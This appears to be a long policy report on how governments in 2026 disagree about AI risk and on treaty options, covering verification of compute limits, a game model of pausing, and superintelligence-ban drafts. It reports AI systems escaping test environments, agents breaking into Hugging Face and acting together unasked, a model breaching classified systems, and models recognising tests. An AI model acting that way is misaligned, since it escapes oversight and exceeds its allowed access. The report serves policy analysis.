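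Governments accept a similar inference about biological weapons. Ministers at Seoul called the risk severe, although no one is known to have caused a pandemic with a chatbot's help and the best trial found no clear benefit to novices. Their inference was easier to support in one respect, because epidemics have killed millions of people, whereas no one has yet seen an AI system that people were unable to stop.

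## Why do governments disagree about AI systems as a source of harm?

After the incidents of 2026, governments still disagreed about AI systems that act on their own. In September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Two months later the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet neither government wants to slow the technology down, and between those two statements they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Officials' beliefs about the danger are therefore a poor guide to what they will accept.

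### The United States

The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which both name AI systems as a possible source of serious harm. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight in 2025. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later. That order asks companies to let officials check new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release, but companies may refuse.

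At first the Trump administration objected mainly to international bodies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said too many joint efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, extended the objection to the subject of safety itself. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he "totally" rejected global governance of AI and said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

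American officials are more willing to cooperate against harms they regard as real. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. People cause most of these harms deliberately, though an AI agent could attack infrastructure without being told to. Helberg said the administration had not yet decided how far to cooperate.

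Trump's language hardened in September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes his post about the "HOAX" and another in which he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later, he said at the UN that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

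Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent moved in the other direction. In May he said talks with China were meant to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, as diena.lt's *Bessentas* reported. By late September he was saying the talks could also cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

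In an Axios interview that the Egyptian news site El Balad summarised, Bessent still called warnings of an existential threat exaggerated and unhelpful. He said that executives who wanted slower development should slow down themselves. He seems to think governments should prepare for an emergency involving uncontrolled agents but leave prevention to the companies.

By November Trump had become less dismissive. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

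Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict what companies may build. Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, introduced two bills in June on the duties of people, aiming to preserve human accountability and judgement in the military's use of AI. Neither bill has passed.

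### China

China's regulators raised loss of control over AI in an official document before any of the incidents. The AI safety framework of September 2024, which the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw, said nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and then competing with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the September 2025 version added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the scenario. The new version also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

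At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked delegates, among other questions, "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He said AI should always remain under human control and compared it to a powerful horse that needs a rider. He also opposed restricting other countries' access to technology in the name of national security, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026).

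China has backed these statements with some rules. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines therefore treat human control as both a property of the system and a duty on people. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

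On 16 November the party journal *Qiushi* published the strongest warning so far. Its essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning is a single sentence in a long essay. The same paragraph describes deepfakes of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Much of the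 rest of the essay concerns inequality between countries, slow negotiations and American export controls.

The remedies in *Qiushi* are milder than the warning and do not include slowing development. It calls for safety red lines without saying where they should be, and would leave industry reasonable room to experiment. It says each country should choose its own form of regulation. Because the big powers distrust each other, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

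In September, Chinese state media had already rejected a slowdown. China Daily compared the American executives' proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

### Britain and the European Union

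British ministers have accepted the warnings most openly. As deputy prime minister, Lammy told the Security Council in September 2025 that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). A year later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that company leaders were saying they could not prevent disaster on their own. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He wants a single set of global standards, according to *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). That goes further than Britain's complaint at the Paris summit that the text was too vague.

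The European Union has gone further in law than in speeches. Its code of practice requires signatories to examine loss of control for every model with systemic risk. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present with the start of the atomic age and said "the international community must now regulate AI". The Americans have pressed the EU to do less. In Brussels in April 2026, Helberg said European rules were driving American companies away and Europe's lag in technology would take years to reverse. Three months later, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems but kept those for the most capable general-purpose models.

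### Developing countries

Many developing countries were wary of the word "safety" when governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the talks, told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg that the word met considerable resistance. Some delegates asked whether rich countries were "framing safety as a way to prevent access" to a technology that could speed up developing countries' progress. They suspected an arrangement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries keep nuclear weapons and the other members promise never to acquire them.

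The concentration of the AI industry helps to explain the suspicion. *Qiushi* cites a World Bank finding that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital in the field. A government with none of these has more reason to fear missing out on the technology than to fear that one of its own companies will lose control of a model.

China has taken up this complaint, as its UN ambassador's remark about a "rich people's game" showed. It and Zambia also lead a group of countries interested in building AI capacity, according to Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’*. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, and Kratsios promised loans and technical volunteers to countries that import American AI. Chinese and American officials evidently think these governments want access to AI above all.

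Dwan sees this changing, with governments newly willing to discuss safety and risk management. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count alone is weak evidence of this change, because the speakers' subjects included fair access as well as control. A clearer example is Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who warned the Assembly against technologies that develop without rules, transparency or ethical limits. South Africa's leader also backed the September call for control of frontier models. Even so, the November committee vote on Russia's draft showed how easily a UN debate on AI becomes a dispute about sharing technology.

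### A tool or an agent?

Governments may disagree because their officials have different ideas of what AI is. If AI is a tool, its users are responsible for any harm, and a government can prosecute them or keep the tool from people who would misuse it. If AI can pursue its own aims, those measures are not enough. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Persuasion, argues that the international security system assumes people control the most dangerous weapons, but that superintelligent systems would be agents no one could control.

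The American statements fit this explanation well. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Security Council that the government had clarified its law enforcement powers against "harmful uses" of AI. The phrase implies that a person is using the AI. In New Delhi he announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, but presented it as a way to build public confidence in a new product.

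China does not fit the pattern, because its 2024 framework describes a system that copies itself and seeks power, which is about as far from a tool as an official text has gone, yet Beijing refuses to slow down. Chinese officials also describe the danger in different ways. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about models that leave their test environments and attack outside systems. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that enemies could use American models against China's infrastructure. How officials see the danger may depend on their job as much as on their country, since a security ministry looks for enemies and a regulator supervises products.

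### Uncertain evidence

Kratsios's phrase "speculative risks" suggests a simpler reason for the disagreement, that some governments do not think anyone has shown the danger to be real. If so, positions should have moved as evidence arrived in 2026, and several did. Bessent added uncontrolled agents to his list of subjects between May and September, and the OpenAI break-in became public in July. Wang warned about escapes from test environments weeks after a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escaped from one at the UK AI Security Institute. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

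But the Chinese framework and the Bletchley Declaration came before this better evidence, and Trump's "HOAX" post came two months after the break-in, so the evidence had not persuaded him. Governments also do not demand equally strong evidence on every risk, as their readiness to act on AI-assisted biological weapons shows.

The type of evidence may matter more than the amount. *Persuasion* says that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and credits this with prompting the June executive order. The administration dismisses speculative risks, but it evidently responds to a demonstration on its own computers, at least when the demonstration shows what an attacker could do with a model. No one could demonstrate a permanent loss of control in this way without causing it.

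### The cost of slowing down

Some countries would lose far more than others from limits on frontier models. The United States would risk its lead, and Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent supported him, saying Americans could not let the Chinese overtake them. China would risk being stuck in second place. It has been pushing AI into every industry since early 2026, and *The Nation* reports that its AI-related industries were worth more than one trillion yuan in 2025. The countries behind Finland and Norway's call for control would give up little, because hardly any of their companies work at the frontier.

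This explanation covers the main positions better than the previous two, but China and the United States have both sometimes chosen to accept setbacks to their own AI companies. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, although China was already behind. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to disable both for everyone. No summit has proposed so strict a limit on a frontier model.

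Each government imposed these limits on its own companies when it chose, and could lift them when it wished. Under an international limit, governments would lose this freedom, and a rival might cheat. The United States therefore objects partly because it would no longer make the decision itself. Russia's position also suggests that governments want to keep this decision, since Russia has few advanced models to protect but still insists that each state choose its own controls.

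### Whose lead would the rules protect?

Chinese editorial writers and the diplomats Dwan describes both fear that safety rules would preserve the present order. The fear has some basis. In a September essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation with China on the pace of development. He also said that the United States should slow China's progress, including by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, according to AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Beijing could reasonably conclude that the plan was for both countries to slow down while the United States stayed ahead.

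Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. The distinction is useful because a company can benefit from a true warning. Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its content. A ban on models above a certain capability would protect their position if only they had already passed that level, whereas a duty to test and report would burden them most, since they build the models that would need testing.

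The United States has the most to gain from such protection, but it opposes the rules. If they mainly served American companies, Trump would have reason to welcome them. Instead, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Kratsios even makes the developing countries' argument, claiming that a focus on risk protects incumbents. Lula's position does not fit this explanation either, because Brazil has no frontier company and he sees regulation as a way to restrain the large foreign ones.

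### Institutions that look for a culprit

Police work, court cases and arms control all start with identifying who was responsible. Governments already have offices, budgets and treaties for misuse, so they don't need a new institution to affirm that an existing crime is still a crime when someone uses AI to commit it. When Trump told reporters that the industry should largely regulate itself, he pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as the bodies that would enforce the law. The Security Council can discuss terrorists who use AI because it has had counter-terrorism bodies since 2001. No UN body has the job of dealing with an AI agent that is not acting on anyone's instructions.

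France's handling of the September Council meeting shows how strong this tendency is. The meeting was about frontier AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives people easier access to dangerous expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which is an older concern than loss of control.

The EU's rules and China's guidelines for agents are counterexamples. Both place duties on developers before anything has gone wrong and even if no one meant harm, as governments have long done for medicines and aircraft. So domestic law can adapt when a government wants it to. Habit is a better explanation in international law, where states have fewer models to copy and any new body needs the consent of the countries it would supervise. Even there, habit alone can't explain the American position, because the administration opposes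 creating such a body.

### Facts, priorities or remedies?

Some of the disagreement is about facts, but most of that is within the US government. The president calls the danger a hoax, while the Treasury secretary considers it serious enough to put uncontrolled agents on the agenda with China. The gap between the United States and China is smaller. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

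Priorities explain much of the developing countries' position. A minister can believe that AI systems might one day escape control and still spend a small budget on computing power and training. That belief conflicts with the spending only when someone proposes a rule that would make the technology more expensive or harder to get.

For the two leading powers, the disagreement is largely about remedies, and China is the best evidence. Its government has the most explicit official scenarios of the danger, yet it proposes national rules, UN coordination and shared technology rather than accepting limits. This suggests that doubt about the danger is not the only reason governments refuse limits. Beijing would support one international test. Its position paper to a UN cybersecurity meeting in July 2026 called for a global system for rating the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, according to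 Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). The position paper also says that every country may choose its own path in AI and that none should have to take sides.

American officials want warnings about incidents, voluntary reviews before release and exchanges of good practice, but they refuse an international regulator. Trump has also supported independent auditors under a non-binding agreement with companies. The White House adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could neither trust China nor check its compliance. An account linked to Chinese state media demanded that Washington first show that safety rules bind its own companies.

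The facts still matter. A government that expects a catastrophe should give up more to avoid it, and neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it thought one was close. China's essayists may sincerely believe in a danger that they place decades away, and an official text is easy to write. If both governments judged that loss of control was likely within a year or two, that could change what they would accept. But persuading them that it is merely possible would achieve little, because Beijing already says it is.

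### Misuse is disputed too

Agreement on misuse looks firmer partly because governments seldom say which uses they mean. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that the United States warned at that 2023 meeting against using AI to censor or repress people. Chen Yixin's list of dangers includes threats to China's political and ideological security from people "with ulterior motives". Chen would probably call it misuse if a dissident used a chatbot to write a pamphlet against the Communist Party, while the American government of 2023 would more likely have used the word for software that blocked the pamphlet.

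Governments disagree even about terrorism. In September 2026 the Security Council prepared its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks beforehand were tense, both over which groups to name and over new language on technology. The United States and China also disagree about what counts as theft. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, while China says the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

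States also exempt their own military and security programmes, which each government would describe as defence. The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses. In its position paper, China asks countries not to damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, but Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude. Six days after Trump met Xi in Washington, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

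The firmest wording on misuse, in Resolution 1540 and at Seoul, is about non-state actors and about weapons that most states have already given up. A government can agree to it without changing what its own armed forces or intelligence services do.

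## How would a treaty on AI systems differ from one on misuse, and which should come first?

A treaty on AI misuse would mostly extend what governments already do about crime and weapons. A treaty on harmful behaviour by AI systems would have to restrict lawful work by companies that mean no harm, before anything has gone wrong. Governments would accept that only with some proof that their rivals had accepted it too, so this kind of treaty would depend much more on verification.

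### The duties compared

Under a misuse treaty, governments would make it a crime to use AI for attacks such as hacking or building a pathogen, and most already have laws that cover this. They would require AI companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Firms that make DNA to order would have to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying, because instructions for making a virus are of little use to someone who cannot get the material. Governments would also share warnings, so that if an American company banned a customer for seeking help with a nerve agent, a Chinese company could watch for the same person.

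A treaty on AI systems would put its main duties on developers. Because a model cannot be tested before it is trained, the treaty could require a regulator to approve a training plan first, stating how much computing power the company would use and when it would pause to test the model. The company would also have to test the model before using it internally, not just before release, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The treaty could also limit the size of models that anyone may train, and give an authority the power to halt a training run or switch off a system.

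| Treaty | Duty | How another country could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminal laws | Read the statutes and court records | Offenders whom the state protects |
| Misuse | Safeguards against dangerous requests | Send such requests to the public version of the model | Downloaded models, whose users can remove the safeguards |
| Misuse | Screening of DNA orders | Place disguised test orders | Laboratories that make their own DNA |
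| Misuse | Shared warnings | Compare the warnings with later attacks | Warnings that a government kept to itself |
| AI systems | Tests before training or release | Watch the tests or repeat them | Models that behave differently when they recognise a test |
| AI systems | Limits on training | Track chips and inspect data centres | Small or hidden data centres |
| AI systems | Limits on research | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | Work by a small, loyal team |
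| AI systems | Power to stop | Carry out a trial shutdown | Copies running somewhere else |

### Finding the chips

White House adviser David Sacks doubts that anyone could check China's compliance, and sees this as a difference from nuclear arms in the Cold War, AP reports. Most of the verification methods that researchers worked on in 2025 and 2026 start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals and divided verification into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible today. Inspectors could watch known data centres with cameras and power meters, and could cut the power if doubts remained. New chips are traceable because the Taiwanese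 company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the data centres for only 15% of those 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large ones. Satellite images reliably reveal a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because of its unusual cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government trying to hide a site might be able to conceal 10,000 chips or more.

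How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit on training, which drafts usually measure in total computing operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while two of the other drafts in the review set the limit at 10^27. An H100 chip is rated at almost 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, the 100 chips in the container would pass the lower limit in about eight months. Passing the higher limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. The lower limit would allow fewer dangerous models, but inspectors would find it far harder to enforce.

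Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by banning any cluster of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations at the same speed per chip. Inspectors would still have to find the clusters of 100, which neither satellites nor electricity records can identify.

The difficulty grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in just over two years and 100 in just over four. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns of progress in distributed training, which would let a country train one model across many separate sites instead of in a single large building.

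### Checking what the chips are doing

Even when inspectors know about a data centre, they still have to find out what it is doing without seeing its owner's secrets. They may also distrust any monitoring chip made by the other side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that needs no such chip. The inspecting side records a timestamped fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering and leaving the data centre. The hash does not reveal the data. When inspectors ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic, which leaves little room for undeclared work.

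*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspection visits to data centres as "currently deployable", but notes that they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying new tools on American export controls first. One tool times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, which shows the farthest the chip could be from that server. Experience with these tools could later support an international agreement. China may see this approach less favourably, because the tool would first be used to keep chips out of China.

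Research leaves fewer physical traces than training, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this could work because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Some of the research they would ban isn't dangerous in itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of decentralised training methods, which would make the rest of the treaty harder to check.

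Verification methods such as counting chips can measure how much AI training a country does, but they don't show whether a model obeys people. A model's tendencies have to be inferred from behavioural tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests. A treaty could therefore verify a limit on the scale of training with much more confidence than a promise that a system will stay under control.

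Sacks is wrong about large data centres and the supply of new chips, but mostly right about small, hidden sites. Intelligence agencies may still be able to find those smaller sites. The technical replies leave out some of the politics. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen once someone finds a violation. They also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study.

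### A game between two states

States can agree to a treaty even when verification is weak, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. How much a state needs to check compliance depends on how much it would lose if the other side cheated. A simple game with invented numbers shows why this need differs between a treaty on AI systems and one on misuse.

Suppose that safeguards against misuse impose a burden of 1 unit on a state and prevent 2 units of harm to it, whatever the other state does. Each state has a net gain of 1 from adopting them, so both do, even without a treaty or inspections.

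Now suppose that each state must choose whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or to race ahead. A state that races alone gains 5, and a state that pauses alone loses 5. A disaster would cost each of them 100. Its probability is p if both race, half of p if only one does, and zero if neither does. The table gives the expected result for a state, depending on its own choice and the other's:

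| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0 | −5 − 50p |
| **It races** | 5 − 50p | −100p |

In both columns, racing is better than pausing by 5 − 50p. Whatever the other state does, a state should therefore race if it puts the risk, p, below 10% and pause if it puts it above 10%.

If both states believe the risk is 4%, both race and each can expect to lose 4. If both paused instead, neither would lose anything. But each would then be tempted to cheat, because it could expect to gain 3 by racing alone. A treaty with good verification could help both states in this case. If both believe the risk is 20%, each pauses without a treaty.

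The hardest case is a disagreement about the risk. Suppose one state thinks the risk is 4% and races, while the other thinks it is 20% and pauses. The cautious state expects to lose 15 and badly wants a treaty. The other expects to gain 3 by racing alone, so it would refuse even a treaty that inspectors could enforce perfectly. The cautious state cannot credibly threaten to race in return, because it would then expect to lose 20. It could instead offer something worth more than 3, such as lower tariffs, or try to change the other state's estimate.

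Experts disagree about the risk too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The match with the threshold in the game is a coincidence. If a state gained 20 by racing alone and lost 20 by pausing alone, the threshold would rise to 40%. A president who values winning enough could therefore accept a high estimate of the danger and still race.

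The assumption that a lone racer halves the risk also matters. If one racer were as dangerous as two, a state would always race once the other did, since pausing would not make it safer. But if p were above 5%, neither state would want to race first. Both could then settle on pausing if each trusted the other to do the same, so verification would be very valuable.

The game leaves out much else:

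- States meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later.
- Companies make many of the decisions, and more than two countries matter.
- A mutual pause would cost something, because people would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits of AI.
- States can slow down without stopping.
- Misuse safeguards in one country depend partly on the other, since a criminal can download a foreign model that has none.

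### The call for red lines

Current proposals differ in how much they would require of governments and which danger they address. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organisers included the French group CeSIA.

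The call's examples cover both kinds of risk. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance would restrict people, while a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, or that people cannot immediately switch off, would restrict what developers may build. The organisers left the final choice of bans to governments. That made the call easier to sign but gave negotiators no treaty text to work from. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list of bans.

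### Drafts of a superintelligence ban

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Persuasion, the prominent Americans who called for a ban that autumn ranged from Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have also asked for binding limits.

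The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States shows what a ban might involve. The United States and China would lead an executive council. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. Members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt might last for decades.

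The draft's main purpose is to prevent misaligned systems from taking power from people, though the researchers argue that a halt would also reduce future misuse. A halt would do less about present misuse, because the draft preserves access to existing models, some of which can already carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow for a new model. Governments would still need measures against misuse.

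Scher and colleagues concede that the draft has major drawbacks. It would mean giving up benefits from more capable AI, ending the American lead, and letting governments monitor researchers, a power they could abuse. But they argue that the present course could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

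Nuclear arms control is a weaker precedent for a ban on superintelligence than it looks. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, arguing for a ban in Persuasion, finds it encouraging because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has so far survived these failures, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to hold without a single failure, according to Scher and colleagues.

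### The developers' calls to slow down

The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare, through international coordination, to "pace" the use of AI in AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on something nobody asked them to do. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet.

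Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate on common standards and limits on speed, and their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. His essay mentions misuse among the risks, but both its reasons for slowing down concern AI systems themselves. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised similar access for evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

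Slowing AI development is a much smaller request than halting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If the United States kept its chip restrictions on China, as Amodei wants, it would be asking the weaker side to accept a slower race that it would still lose.

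A limit on the speed of AI progress also needs a way to measure that progress. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. This would capture gains in efficiency that a count of computing operations misses. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity although the later model was far more capable, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

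The White House turned part of the developers' programme into a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed on 29 September. Under the accord, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, companies should monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should check this work, and a board committee should oversee it.

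The two-page accord covers both misuse and harmful behaviour by AI systems. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement and doesn't limit development. The outside checks may also be weaker than companies first promised. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

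### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when it hosts the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the compact's aims on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public benefits from AI, which stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

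The first aim concerns the system itself, because a person cannot intervene successfully if the system does not respond. The last concerns misuse, and the two in between would help with both. So far, the compact sets no limit on development. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and these should show how precise the British government wants to be.

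The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute itself believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but remains "highly uncertain" about this. The institute is more confident that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

No other government appears to have endorsed the compact yet. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a compact that all three accepted would mean more than the calls Finland, Norway and France organised without them. But G20 members normally adopt joint texts by consensus, and the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. The most likely compromise would keep the wording about bad actors and public benefit but soften the part about stepping in.

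### The case for starting with misuse

A misuse agreement would be easier to reach than one on the behaviour of AI systems. Negotiators could build on existing weapons conventions, and the safeguards cost little compared with a pause in AI development. Officials who compared how they test whether a model can help someone misuse pathogens would also learn how the other side's institutes work and whom to call. They would need the same contacts and laboratories to compare tests of whether a model evades oversight.

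Even people who want much more accept that governments should start with small steps. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control often has, and working up to their full agreement. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told AP before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries.

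It is less clear how much trust an easy agreement would build. In the game, each state adopts safeguards against misuse whatever the other does, because they serve its own interest. A state that keeps such a promise gives little evidence that it would keep one that went against its interest.

The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public and showed that the rivals could reach an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But testing moved underground, and most nuclear tests in history took place after the ban. Governments did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

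### The case against waiting

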